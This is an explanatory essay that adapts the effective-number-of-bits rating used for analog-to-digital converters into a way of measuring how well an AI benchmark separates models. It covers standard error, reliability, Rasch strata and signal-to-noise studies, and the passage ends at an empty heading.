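# Effective number of bits as a measure of how well an AI benchmark tells models apart

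## How engineers rate an analog-to-digital converter in effective bits

The effective number of bits (ENOB) measures how precisely an analog-to-digital converter turns a voltage into a number. A converter's nominal resolution is the number of bits in its output, but every real converter makes errors that leave some of those bits useless. ENOB is the number of bits at which an ideal converter would be exactly as inaccurate as the real one. A converter sold as 12-bit may have an ENOB of 10.5. Engineers use ENOB to compare converters and to decide whether one is good enough for a particular use, such as a radar receiver or an oscilloscope.

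A similar question arises with AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually as a percentage. If one model scores 71.3% and another 72.1%, the gap may reflect a difference between the models or only the luck of which questions went into the test. Like a converter, a benchmark outputs one of a limited number of values, with some error. The ENOB formula needs only a range and an error, so one can compute it for a benchmark too. Nobody appears to have published such a rating for AI benchmarks under this name, so the rating combines published parts but is not an established metric. It also has the same considerable ambiguities as ENOB for converters.

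### Steps and quantization error

A converter samples a voltage at regular moments and assigns each sample to one of a fixed set of output codes. IEEE (2011), the engineers' association that maintains the main standard for testing converters, models the ideal device as a staircase. The device divides its full scale, the range of voltages it accepts, into equal intervals, each with its own code. A converter with b bits has 2^b codes, so an 8-bit converter has 256, a 12-bit one has 4,096, and a 24-bit one has about 16.8 million. The width of one interval, written Δ, is the full scale divided by 2^b. Some converters have a number of codes that is not a power of two, so b, the base-2 logarithm of that number, is not whole.

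Even a perfect staircase loses something, because all voltages within one interval get the same code. The best reading of a code is the midpoint of its interval, so the error lies anywhere between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2. This is the quantization error. To find its typical size, Man, in *Quantization Noise*, a tutorial from the chip maker Analog Devices, feeds the ideal converter a steadily rising voltage. The error then traces a sawtooth, climbing from −Δ/2 to +Δ/2 and dropping back at each new code. It spends equally long at every value in between, so the mean of its square is

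(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de, taken from −Δ/2 to +Δ/2, = (1/Δ) × (2/3)(Δ/2)³ = Δ²/12.

The square root of this, Δ/√12, is the root-mean-square (rms) error, about 0.29 of a step. The √12 in the ENOB formula comes from this error.

The derivation assumes that the error is uncorrelated with the signal. Man considers this safe in most cases above six bits, as long as the signal's frequency is not an exact submultiple of the sampling rate. With fewer bits, the signal crosses so few steps that the error starts to correlate with it.

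The next step compares the error with a signal. Engineers take a sine wave that just fills the full scale. Its amplitude is half the full scale, or Δ × 2^b / 2, and the rms value of any sine wave is its amplitude divided by √2. The ratio of signal to error is therefore

(Δ × 2^b / 2√2) ÷ (Δ/√12) = 2^b × √1.5.

Engineers write such ratios in decibels, which for rms values means twenty times the base-10 logarithm. Each factor of 2 contributes 6.02 decibels and the √1.5 contributes 1.76, so an ideal b-bit converter has a signal-to-noise ratio of

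6.02b + 1.76 dB.

For 12 bits this is 74 dB. Each further bit halves the step and adds about 6 dB.

### From SINAD to effective bits

Real converters fall short of that figure because their circuits add thermal noise, their clocks jitter, their steps are not all equally wide, and their input stages are slightly nonlinear. Some of these errors are random and differ each time the converter measures the same signal. Others, called distortion, repeat every time. For example, a nonlinear input stage adds harmonics to a pure sine wave, which are fainter sine waves at two, three and more times its frequency.

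The signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio, or SINAD, includes both random noise and distortion. It is the rms value of the signal divided by the rms value of everything else in the output, excluding any constant offset. Noise and distortion add as squares, so the smaller of the two often has little effect on the total. Kester (2008), in *Understand SINAD, ENOB, SNR, THD, THD + N, and SFDR*, gives simulated figures for the AD9444, a 14-bit Analog Devices chip. The signal is 73.42 dB above the noise alone, 86.31 dB above the harmonic distortion alone, and 73.20 dB above the two combined.

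ENOB follows from asking which ideal converter would have the same ratio. Setting SINAD equal to 6.02b + 1.76 and solving for b gives

ENOB = (SINAD − 1.76) / 6.02.

The AD9444, a 14-bit converter, has 11.9 effective bits in Kester's simulation. An ideal 14-bit converter would have 14 effective bits, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 86.0 dB. Errors therefore reduce the AD9444's resolution by about two bits, and nearly all of that loss comes from random noise.

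A second form of the same formula dispenses with sine waves and decibels. Let σ stand for the rms error of the real converter, noise and distortion together. A full-scale sine wave has an rms value of full scale / 2√2, so its ratio to the error is full scale / (2√2 × σ). Setting this equal to 2^b × √1.5 and moving the constants to one side gives 2^b = full scale / (2√2 × √1.5 × σ). The constants multiply out to √12, and so

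ENOB = log2( full scale / (σ√12) ).

IEEE states the rating in this form. In words, the effective number of bits is the number of bits of an ideal converter whose rms quantization error equals the rms noise and distortion of the converter under test. This definition compares sizes of error, so reading the result as an amount of information takes further assumptions.

The two forms can disagree if the test signal does not fill the converter's range. A weaker sine wave lowers SINAD even when the converter's errors stay the same, so Kester adds a correction of twenty times the logarithm of full-scale amplitude over actual amplitude before converting to bits. The second form needs no correction because it does not include the signal's amplitude. It does need a stated full scale, which for a converter is set by the hardware.

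A converter's nominal bit count can be accurate even when its ENOB is lower. In *Resolution vs. ENOB*, Buchanan describes a customer who complained that a 12-bit converter with 10.5 effective bits seemed to be missing 1.5 bits of performance. Buchanan replied that the converter's steps are even to within one 12-bit step, which is what the "12" means. The converter had fewer effective bits because of its speed, 500 million samples a second. A successful 12-bit converter from 25 years earlier, also with 10.5 effective bits, took 10 million.

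### The sine-wave test

IEEE prescribes how to measure the error σ. The tester feeds the converter a sine wave, filtered to be as pure as possible, with an amplitude between 90% and 100% of full scale, and records the output. The tester then fits a sine wave to the record by least squares, varying its amplitude, phase, offset and frequency. Subtracting the fitted wave from the record leaves the residuals, and their rms value is σ.

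Engineers test with sine waves even when the converter will later record other kinds of signals, because they can produce sine waves very accurately and check their purity with a spectrum analyzer. A sine wave also passes through any linear circuit as a sine wave of the same frequency, with only its size and timing changed. The fit adjusts for these changes and for a constant offset, so reading every voltage 1% too high or one millivolt too low doesn't lower a converter's rating. ENOB measures how well a converter distinguishes different inputs, and a user who cares about absolute values must check gain and offset separately.

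A 200 kHz sine wave sampled a million times a second is sampled at the same five points of its cycle over and over, so even a long record would test only a few of the converter's codes. IEEE therefore recommends recording a whole number of cycles that shares no common factor with the number of samples, so that every sample falls on a different point of the cycle. To reach every code of an ideal b-bit converter, the record needs at least π × 2^b samples, or nearly 13,000 for 12 bits.

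Faults in the test signal lower the converter's measured rating. IEEE calculates that no converter can score above 7.0 bits if the timing of the sine wave varies by a thousandth of a cycle, or above 10.3 bits if it varies by a ten-thousandth. Harmonics in the source have a smaller effect, lowering the rating by at most 0.14 bits when they are a tenth of the converter's own distortion.

The result also depends on the test conditions. Errors usually grow with the frequency of the input, so IEEE requires testers to state the input's frequency and amplitude along with the rating. Knierim's slides from the oscilloscope maker Tektronix, *Digital Waveform Recorders*, add input range, sample rate and bandwidth setting to the list, and plot effective bits against frequency. The rating lumps all the faults together, which some engineers criticize, so Knierim treats a poor figure as a reason to look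 for the particular fault behind it. The equations above come from the edition of the standard that IEEE approved in 2010, which IEEE (2023) has since replaced.

### Effective resolution and noise-free resolution

Makers of slow, high-resolution converters, such as those in weighing scales and thermometers, often quote other figures. Their customers measure voltages that barely change, so they care about how much the reading varies while the input is constant, and little about the distortion of a fast sine wave. Analog Devices' *ADC Input Noise* models this variation as a noise source in series with the input of a noise-free converter, and treats it separately from quantization error.

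In a simple test for noise, the tester connects the converter's inputs together, so that the true voltage is zero, and records the spread of the output codes. All About Circuits, an electronics reference site, calls this the input-short method and contrasts it with the sine-wave method. IEEE has a more careful version for random noise, in which the tester takes two records of the same steady input and subtracts one from the other. Errors that occur at the same place in both records cancel, and half the mean squared difference is the noise variance σ².

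From this σ come two more ratings. Analog Devices' *Understanding Noise, ENOB, and Effective Resolution in Analog-to-Digital Converters* (2012) sets them beside ENOB:

effective resolution = log2( full scale / σ )

noise-free resolution = log2( full scale / peak-to-peak noise ), with peak-to-peak noise usually taken as 6.6σ.

Effective resolution leaves out the √12, so it is 1.79 bits higher than ENOB for the same σ. Noise-free resolution is stricter and counts only the bits that stay steady from one reading to the next, like the digits on a laboratory multimeter that do not flicker. Its factor of 6.6 comes from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, in which 99.9% of readings fall within 3.3σ on either side of the mean. Because log₂ 6.6 is about 2.7, noise-free resolution is 2.7 bits lower than effective resolution.

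All three have the form log2(full scale / kσ), where k is the number of standard deviations that count as one distinguishable step. They set k to 1, 3.46 and 6.6. Holub and Vedral (2002), in *Aspects of ADC Effective Resolution*, noticed that the middle value is √12, which is the distance between the limits, in standard deviations, when noise is spread evenly between two limits. For Gaussian noise, which has no limits, they propose choosing k to match the desired confidence, for instance 4 for 95%.

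Holub and Vedral say that effective resolution has no universal definition, and they call the common one misleading because it divides a peak-to-peak quantity by an rms one. They consider a 12-bit converter with a 10-volt range and 2.19 millivolts of total noise, about three times the quantization error of an ideal part. Under the common definition, its effective resolution is 12.16 bits, more than the converter has. Multiplying the noise by √12 before dividing gives 10.36 bits, and multiplying it by 4 gives 10.16. A third variant uses the rms value of a full-scale sine wave in place of the full scale and gives 10.66.

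The AD7719, a 24-bit converter for weighing scales and similar instruments, shows how far the ratings of a single chip can differ. For a range of ±2.56 volts, a full scale of 5.12 volts, the Analog Devices data sheet lists an rms noise of 1.25 microvolts at the slowest setting, 5.35 readings a second. The full scale is 4,096,000 times the noise. McCarthy (2003) uses the same figures in *Peak-to-Peak Resolution Versus Effective Resolution*, an application note from the same company, to explain the difference between two of the ratings. McCarthy uses a different formula, however, which expresses the ratio of full scale to noise in decibels, subtracts 1.76 and divides by 6.02.

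| Rating of the AD7719 | How to compute it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effective resolution | log2(full scale / σ) | 21.97 |
| McCarthy's effective resolution | (20 log10(full scale / σ) − 1.76) / 6.02 | 21.68 |
| ENOB formula | log2(full scale / (σ√12)) | 20.17 |
| Noise-free resolution | log2(full scale / 6.6σ) | 19.24 |
| McCarthy's peak-to-peak resolution | (20 log10(full scale / 6.6σ) − 1.76) / 6.02 | 18.95 |

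McCarthy's calculation should not include the 1.76, which comes from the rms value of a sine wave, because the formula uses the whole 5.12-volt span instead. The error lowers each result by 0.29 bits. McCarthy's rounded results are 21.7 and 19, while the plain definitions give 22.0 and 19.2. The data sheet also lists 19.2. The σ in the ENOB row comes from a steady input, and a sine-wave test would add distortion and give a lower figure.

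The top and bottom rows of the table differ by three bits, a factor of eight in the smallest difference the chip supposedly resolves, even though nothing about the chip changes between rows. McCarthy concludes that buyers cannot directly compare ratings from different companies, since a part rated by peak-to-peak resolution looks worse than an equal part rated by effective resolution.

The labels do not reliably show which quantity is meant. Knierim gives "effective resolution" as another name for ENOB. Analog Devices' *How to Calculate ENOB for ADC Dynamic Performance Measurement* (2019) prints a calculated and a measured ENOB for a 24-bit chip, the MAX11216. In the buffered setting, the two agree to within about half a bit at 1,000 readings a second and above. At the slowest rate, the calculated values are about 19.6 bits, while the measured ones range from 24.5 to 25.2. A 24-bit output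 always contains at least the quantization error of an ideal 24-bit converter, so its ENOB cannot exceed 24 under the IEEE definition, and the measured column cannot follow that definition.

Other fields have adopted the formula and are also inconsistent in how they use it. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) applies the IEEE definition to chips that multiply matrices with light, where σ is the noise of an analog computation and the full scale is the range of the product. It notes that published work in the field usually omits the √12, which raises the rating by 1.79 bits. One system with a published resolution of 3.5 bits has an ENOB of 1.7. The same discrepancy would be a minor problem at 20 bits, but here it is about half the published rating. A bit rating can't be interpreted without knowing the formula, the full scale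 and what σ includes, and this matters more when the rating is low.

### One more bit for four times the readings

Averaging reduces noise that varies independently from reading to reading. The mean of M such readings has variance σ²/M, so its standard deviation is σ/√M, which adds half of log2(M) bits to the rating in any of the formulas above. Averaging two readings reduces the noise by a factor of √2, the figure given in Texas Instruments' *ADS125H02* (2018) data sheet, and so adds half a bit. Averaging four readings halves the noise and adds one bit, and averaging sixteen adds two. Adding ten bits would take about a million readings.

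Slow converters apply the rule internally. They sample much faster than they report, and a digital filter combines many samples into each output, so lowering the output rate reduces the noise in each reading. Analog Devices publishes figures for the MAX11200, a 24-bit converter. Going from 120 readings a second to 30 lowers the noise from 2.21 to 1.03 microvolts and raises effective resolution from 21.7 to 22.7 bits. Going from 60 to 15 lowers the noise from 1.45 to 0.74 microvolts, which again adds one bit. From 120 readings a second down to one, the rule gives an expected gain of 3.45 bits, and noise-free resolution rises by 3.3 bits.

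In the same table, effective resolution in the wider of the chip's two input ranges is capped at 24.0 bits for the three slowest settings, even though the noise keeps falling. This is because the chip's output is only 24 bits long.

Another limit comes from noise that is not independent from one reading to the next. Slowing the AD7719 from 105 to 20 readings a second should reduce the noise by a factor of 2.3, but it falls by a factor of 5.1. This happens because the converter pushes quantization noise towards high frequencies, where the slower filter removes it. When noise is positively correlated between readings, averaging reduces it by less than the rule predicts. If all readings in a batch share an error, averaging them does not reduce it.

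Averaging repeated records reduces random noise but not distortion, which is the same in every record. By a rough calculation from Kester's figures for the AD9444, which assumes that the noise is independent from record to record, averaging four records of the same sine wave raises ENOB by 0.9 bits, from 11.9 to 12.8. Going from four records to sixteen adds only 0.7 bits, and going from sixteen to sixty-four adds less than 0.4. As the number of records grows, ENOB approaches 14.0 bits, the limit set by distortion alone. The rule that fourfold averaging adds one bit holds only while random noise dominates σ.

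### Items, accuracy and standard error

A benchmark consists of items, each a question or task. In the simplest case, a model gets each item either right or wrong, and its accuracy, p, is the share it gets right. With n items, accuracy can take n + 1 values, so the benchmark's nominal resolution is log2(n + 1) bits. For 400 items that is 8.6 bits, and each item changes accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

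The noise follows from treating the items as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard deviation of the score over such draws is its standard error. Let the model have a probability p of getting any one item right. The item's score is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, the mean of its square is also p (since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0), and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). For n independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n², and so

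standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A model with an accuracy of 70% on 400 items has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, about nine times the smallest step in the score. The averaging rule applies to items as it does to readings, so with 1,600 items the standard error would be 1.15 points. It also depends on the model's accuracy. On 400 items, it is largest at 50% accuracy, at 2.5 points, and falls to 1.1 points at 95%.

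As with the readings above, the formula assumes that the items are independent. If several items depend on the same text passage, a model that misreads the passage tends to miss all of them, and the formula understates the error. The formula also leaves out errors that recur in the same way every time. For example, a grading script that rejects correct answers in an unusual format lowers a model's score on every run and in every draw of items, so adding more items doesn't average the error out.

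## The case for giving a benchmark a rating in bits

To rate a benchmark like a converter, one has to match each quantity in the ENOB formula to something in the benchmark. The input is the model's capability, taken here as the accuracy it would have on the whole pool of items from which the benchmark draws. The output is its accuracy on the n items it actually faces, with a nominal resolution of log2(n + 1) bits. The error σ is the standard error of the score, and the full scale is whatever range of scores one chooses to treat as signal. The result is a bit rating:

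bit rating = log2( full scale / (σ√12) ), published with its full scale and with what σ includes.

The rating in bits is constructed here. The closest published measure is the "resolution ratio" of Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which divides the size of a test by the size needed to tell two particular models apart. That ratio is not in bits, and it describes a pair of models rather than a benchmark. Researchers already use the quantities that go into a bit rating. The data page of *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* lists each benchmark's number of questions and the standard error of a single score. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) break down by source the variance in the rankings of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

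The analogy is imperfect because an engineer can test a converter with a known sine wave, but nobody can test a benchmark with a model of known capability. The benchmark's σ has to come from a statistical formula or from repeated measurement, and both miss distortion. A true ENOB could therefore only be lower than the bit rating.

### A benchmark of 500 items

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, has 500 items. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists its results for 134 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. A benchmark of this size has a nominal resolution of log2(501), or 8.97 bits. For a model that solves half the items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points.

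If the full scale runs from 0 to 100%, it is 44.7 times σ. The effective resolution is then 5.5 bits, the ENOB formula gives 3.7 bits, and the noise-free resolution is 2.8 bits. An ideal converter with 3.7 bits would divide the range into 13 steps of 7.7 points each, so the score has the same rms error as a noiseless score rounded to the nearest step. The 2.8 noise-free bits correspond to about seven levels that would stay steady from one draw of items to the next.

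Hardly any of this loss comes from the size of the steps. Each item is worth 0.2 points, so rounding to whole items, treated as a separate error, would have an rms value of 0.2/√12, or 0.06 points. Errors add as squares, so including this one would raise σ only from 2.236 to 2.237 points and reduce the rating by less than a thousandth of a bit. (Strictly, the standard error already covers rounding, since its formula describes counts of whole items.) Noise removes more than five of the nine nominal bits, whereas the 14-bit AD9444 lost only two.

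At 50% accuracy and over the full range, the bit rating simplifies to ½ log2(n/3). Doubling the number of items adds one bit to the nominal resolution but only half a bit to the rating, so the gap between the two grows with benchmark size. MMLU-Pro, with 12,257 multiple-choice questions, has a nominal resolution of 13.6 bits and would have a rating of 6.0 bits.

These figures use the noise at 50% accuracy, where it is largest. A benchmark's noise varies with accuracy, unlike a converter's, which is roughly constant across its range. For 500 items, averaging the variance p(1 − p)/n over all accuracies from 0 to 100% gives a σ of 1.83 points and a rating of 4.0 bits. Using the noise at 90% accuracy gives 4.4 bits, but the formula does not account for scores bunching together near the ceiling.

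Using the full range also makes the benchmark look better than it is for most purposes, because few people need help telling a model that scores 5% from one that scores 95%. If the leading models all score between 45% and 55%, and those ten points are taken as the full scale, effective resolution falls to 2.2 bits and the bit rating to 0.4. Noise-free resolution is −0.6 bits, because a single model's score would vary over 14.8 points, which is more than the whole range. By the conventional standard that *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* gives for separate scores, two models must differ by 1.96 × 1.41 × σ, which is 6.2 points here. Only models near opposite ends of the range could differ by that much.

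### Bits as information

It is not obvious what a negative number of bits means. The reason it can occur is easier to see in terms of variances. Like quantization error within a step, values spread evenly over any range have a standard deviation of the range divided by √12. The ENOB formula therefore compares two standard deviations, that of an evenly spread signal and that of the noise:

ENOB = ½ log2( signal variance / noise variance ).

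It falls below zero as soon as the noise varies more than the signal.

A slightly different formula avoids negative values. Vadlamani, Sulimany and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Intelligence on Wireless Edge Networks*, study a radio circuit that multiplies numbers by mixing signals, and they ask how much its noisy output reveals about the exact product. The quantity they want is the mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. If signal and noise are both Gaussian, the derivation is short. The uncertainty of a Gaussian quantity with variance v is ½ log2(2πe v) bits. The output has the variance of signal and noise together. Once the input is known, only the noise is left uncertain. Subtracting the second uncertainty from the first cancels the constants and leaves

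mutual information = ½ log2( 1 + signal variance / noise variance ).

Vadlamani and colleagues also call this quantity ENOB, giving the term another meaning. They count as noise every difference between the circuit's result and the exact one, including distortion.

For a benchmark, the signal variance is the variance of the models' true scores. On the 500-item benchmark with models spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the information form gives 3.7 bits, which matches the bit rating to two decimal places except for rounding. When the models span only ten points, the information form gives 0.7 bits and the rating is 0.4. When they span five points, the information form gives 0.25 bits and the rating is −0.6. Identifying which half of the range a model belongs in takes one bit, so a score that carries 0.7 or 0.25 bits cannot do it reliably. This holds even though evenly spread models are not Gaussian,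 because with Gaussian noise the formula gives the most information that any signal of the same variance could carry.

Test designers have long used an equivalent quantity. They treat an observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average over imagined repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Truong and Koyejo apply this definition to AI benchmarks. If the reliability is ρ, noise makes up the remaining 1 − ρ of the observed variance, and the information form becomes

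mutual information = −½ log2( 1 − ρ ).

A reliability of 0.5 is half a bit, 0.75 is one bit and 0.94 is about two. In one of the textbook's examples, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is then 5 × √0.10, or 1.58 points. The information form gives only 1.7 bits, even though a reliability of 0.90 sounds close to perfect.

Reliability also makes the number of bits practical to get, because it can be estimated from a table of which model got which item right, with no new runs. A researcher can split the items at random into two halves, correlate the models' scores on them, and correct the correlation r for the halved length with the formula 2r/(1 + r).

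### Strata and distinct categories

Two other fields turned the ratio of spread to error into a count of distinguishable levels. One is Rasch measurement, which analyzes exams by placing test takers and items on a common scale. Its separation index, G, is the standard deviation of the true measures divided by the rms measurement error. Reliability is G²/(1 + G²), so the information form is ½ log2(1 + G²).

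Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, convert G into a number of strata, which are levels of performance whose centers lie three standard errors apart. The spacing comes from comparing two people. If each measure has a standard error of S, their difference has a standard error of √2 × S, and it has to exceed 1.96 times that, or 2.77 S, to be significant at the 5% level. Three is the convenient round number above 2.77. Fisher (1992), in *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, supplies the other half of the calculation. The useful range of measures is about four true standard deviations, plus one standard error because observed measures spread a little further. Dividing this range by the spacing gives

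strata = (4G + 1) / 3.

The test distinguishes three levels with a G of 2 (a reliability of 0.8) and four with a G of 3 (a reliability of 0.9). Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures*, a help page for Rasch software, gives ranges instead, with two or three levels at 0.8 and three or four at 0.9. The number depends partly on how the tails are treated. Wright and Masters advise using G itself as the number of levels when the extreme performers look like accidents of a normal distribution, and the strata formula when they represent real extremes.

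Manufacturers have a similar count for gauges. In a gauge study, operators measure the same parts several times, and the analyst compares the variation between parts with the variation between repeated measurements. Minitab's software help page *What is the number of distinct categories?* defines the count as 1.41 times the standard deviation of the parts divided by that of the gauge, rounded down. The count is the number of confidence intervals that fit side by side into the product's variation. SigmaZone's *msa statistics* gives the confidence level as 97%. These figures agree if the product's variation is taken as six standard deviations of the parts. Each interval is then 4.24 gauge standard deviations wide, or 2.12 on either side of its center, which covers 97% of Gaussian readings.

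The car industry's measurement manual, which both pages cite, recommends at least five categories. This corresponds to a G of about 3.5, which is equivalent to a reliability of 0.93 or 1.9 bits of information. According to Minitab, a gauge with fewer than two categories is usually of no value for controlling a process, because it cannot distinguish between the parts.

Like the converter ratings, both counts divide a range by a multiple of σ, but they omit the logarithm and take the range from the spread of the people or parts measured. The table shows all the measures for the 500-item benchmark, with σ fixed at 2.24 points and the models' true scores spread evenly over the range.

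| Measure | How to compute it | Models spread over 0–100% | Models spread over 45–55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective resolution | log2(full scale / σ) | 5.5 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Bit rating | log2(full scale / (σ√12)) | 3.7 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Noise-free resolution | log2(full scale / 6.6σ) | 2.8 bits | −0.6 bits |
| Information form | ½ log2(1 + G²) | 3.7 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Reliability | G² / (1 + G²) | 0.99 | 0.63 |
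| Separation, G | true standard deviation / σ | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Strata | (4G + 1) / 3 | 17.5 | 2.1 |
| Distinct categories | 1.41 × G, rounded down | 18 | 1 |

Under the car industry's rule, this benchmark is an excellent gauge for models in general but useless for the leading ones. The leading models' true scores would need a standard deviation of 7.9 points for the benchmark to separate them into five categories, whereas scores spread evenly over ten points have a standard deviation of 2.9.

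### What a common unit offers

The best argument for a rating in bits is that it makes unlike benchmarks comparable. Suppose the same models take two tests. The first has 500 items, and the models' true scores on it have a standard deviation of 3 points. The second has 200 items, but they suit these models better, and the standard deviation is 8 points. With average accuracy near 50% on both, the standard error σ is 2.24 points on the first test and 3.54 on the second. The first test has more items, a smaller standard error and a higher nominal resolution (9.0 bits against 7.7), but the information form gives it only 0.7 bits, against 1.3 for the second. The second test is better for these models because it spreads them further apart relative to its noise.

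Because the rating is a ratio, the unit of the score cancels, so one could compare tests scored in percent, partial credit, money earned or points from head-to-head contests. Reliability has the same advantage, but its values for good tests all fall just below 1, where large improvements look small. An increase from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1.7 bits, as much as an increase from 0 to 0.90.

A rating would also show readers how much of a printed score is noise. A leaderboard that prints accuracy to a tenth of a point uses a scale of 1,001 values, or about ten bits. A rating of "3.7 bits over 0–100%" beside the score would show that most of this precision is spurious. A standard error gives the same information, but readers have to compare it with the range themselves.

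Each added bit takes four times as many items. Raising the 500-item benchmark from 0.4 bits to 2.4 over its ten-point range would take 8,000 items of the same kind. In the information form, the first bits each take more than four times as many. Truong and Koyejo calculate that lengthening a test from 50 items to 200 raises its reliability from 0.80 to 0.94. That is an increase from 1.2 bits to 2.0, a little less than one bit for a fourfold increase in length.

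### The models included set the range

The weak point of the rating is its full scale. A converter's hardware fixes its range, but the only fixed range a benchmark has is 0 to 100%. Any narrower range depends on which models are included. If a group of models scores between 45% and 55%, adding a small model that scores 20% widens the range from 10 points to 35 and raises the rating by 1.8 bits, even though the benchmark is unchanged.

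People who work with the older measures know this problem well. Fisher complains that testers often report reliabilities "as though they were invariable characteristics of tests", when they also depend on who takes the test. Minitab gives the example of a scale with 5-gram increments, which is good enough to weigh out 4,000 grams of one chemical but not 75 grams or 2 grams of others. Winsteps recommends testing people with more extreme abilities to increase reliability. That is sensible advice for calibrating an exam, but a benchmark's publisher could follow it to raise a rating by including a few very weak models. Truong and Koyejo describe the opposite case, a benchmark whose reliability falls from 0.92 overall to below 0.80 among frontier models, or from 1.8 bits to less than 1.2, because the items are too easy for them.

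Noise also widens the range of scores on a leaderboard. Ten draws from a Gaussian distribution span 3.08 standard deviations on average, so ten equally capable models, each tested on its own draw of 500 items, would spread over about 6.9 points. A rating that used this spread as the full scale would count noise as differences in ability.

The correction is to subtract variances, as in Rasch measurement:

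true variance = observed variance − σ².

The calculations above used ten points as the range of true scores, which nobody observes directly. Suppose instead that the observed scores of ten models span ten points. This corresponds to an observed standard deviation of about 3.25 points and a variance of 10.6. Subtracting the noise variance of 5.0 leaves 5.6, so the true standard deviation is 2.4 points and the true range is about 7.3. The bit rating drops from 0.4 to −0.1.

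The observed variance already includes both signal and noise, so the mutual information for these ten models is ½ log2(10.6/5.0), or 0.5 bits. Treating the observed variance as the signal and adding 1 to the ratio would count the noise twice and give 0.8 bits.

The correction is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. First, models on a leaderboard usually answer the same items, so an easy draw of items raises all their scores together without spreading them apart, and the variance to subtract is smaller than σ². Paired comparison, which compares two models item by item, makes use of this. Second, ten models are a small sample. The standard deviation of ten Gaussian scores is uncertain by about 24%, or about a third of a bit. A rating of 0.5 bits from ten models could easily have been 0.2 or 0.8 with ten others of the same kind.

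A defender of the rating can reply that engineers face a milder version of the problem and solve it by stating the input range and test conditions along with the figure. A benchmark's entry could likewise read "0.4 bits over 45–55% accuracy, 500 items, item-sampling noise only". A reader interested in another range can convert the figure by adding the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new range to the old, so doubling the range adds one bit. The reader can also calculate σ from the entry, which gives about 2.2 percentage points.

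Disclosure makes the rating reproducible and removes most of the opportunity to inflate it. Ratings whose ranges include different models are still not comparable, because ten points on a hard mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may correspond to very different gaps in capability. SigmaZone advises choosing the parts for a gauge study at random, so that they represent the parts the gauge will later measure. The equivalent for benchmarks would be to fix a list of models, run all of them on every benchmark being compared, and publish the list with the ratings. The list would need regular replacement as new models appear, and each replacement would change benchmarks' ratings even if their items stayed the same.

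## The case for a signal-to-noise ratio tested against decisions

The ratings so far follow from definitions and don't show that a benchmark with more bits is more useful. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, tested whether a closely related number, a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio, predicts how often people who rely on the benchmark's scores would make the right choice.

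### Decisions with a known outcome

A developer who can afford to train only one large language model has to decide which body of text, or corpus, to train it on. The usual method is to train a small model on each candidate corpus and choose the corpus whose small model scores best. Finding out how often this works requires training large models on the losing corpora too. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this at a modest scale, with 1,050 models trained on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and with three random seeds.

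Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models and the large models agree on the better corpus:

decision accuracy = pairs ranked the same way at both sizes / all pairs.

When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten benchmarks, they got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Among single benchmarks, ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the corpora well even with tiny models, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly beat guessing. Magnusson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how far a benchmark spreads the corpora's scores apart and how little its scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

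### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, combine these two properties in one ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / their mean

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A model changes little between its last checkpoints, yet its scores move up and down. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points. Measuring this noise requires no extra training, because the developer already has the checkpoints. To test whether it can stand in for other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training text in a different order.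 Benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also had high noise from these two sources, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

Two multiple-choice benchmarks show why both parts of the ratio matter. CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, had almost the same signal in one comparison (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA had more noise (0.010, compared with 0.004 for MMLU). Its ratio was therefore about 6, while MMLU's was about 14. With models of 150 million parameters, decision accuracy was 69% on CommonsenseQA and 89% on MMLU.

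The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For the main test, Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on the same 25 corpora, to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters. They took the signal from the 25 small models and the noise from each model's last five checkpoints. On OLMES, a standard suite of multiple-choice benchmarks, signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with decision accuracy, but the signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly (R = 0.791, R² = 0.626). An appendix gives a lower R² of 0.569 for the same measure of signal.

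A second test concerns scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to small models' results and extend to predict a large model's score. Noise here means the variation in score across the last 30 checkpoints of the large model, which has 13 billion parameters. Benchmarks with more noise tended to have larger prediction errors (R = 0.653). Part of the reason is that if the large model's score fluctuates by 2% from checkpoint to checkpoint, a prediction can come closer than that only by luck.

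### The ratio in bits

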